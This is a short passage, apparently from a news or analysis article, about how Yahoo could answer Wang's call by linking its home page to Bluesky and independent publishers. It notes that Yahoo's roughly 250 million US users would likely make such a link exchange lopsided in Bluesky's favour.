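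The two executives agree most clearly on links. Yahoo could answer Wang's call by sending readers from its home page to Bluesky and independent publishers, without waiting for Google to change. Yahoo has about 250 million users in the United States alone, so if it and Bluesky exchanged links, Bluesky would probably gain far more visits than it could send back.
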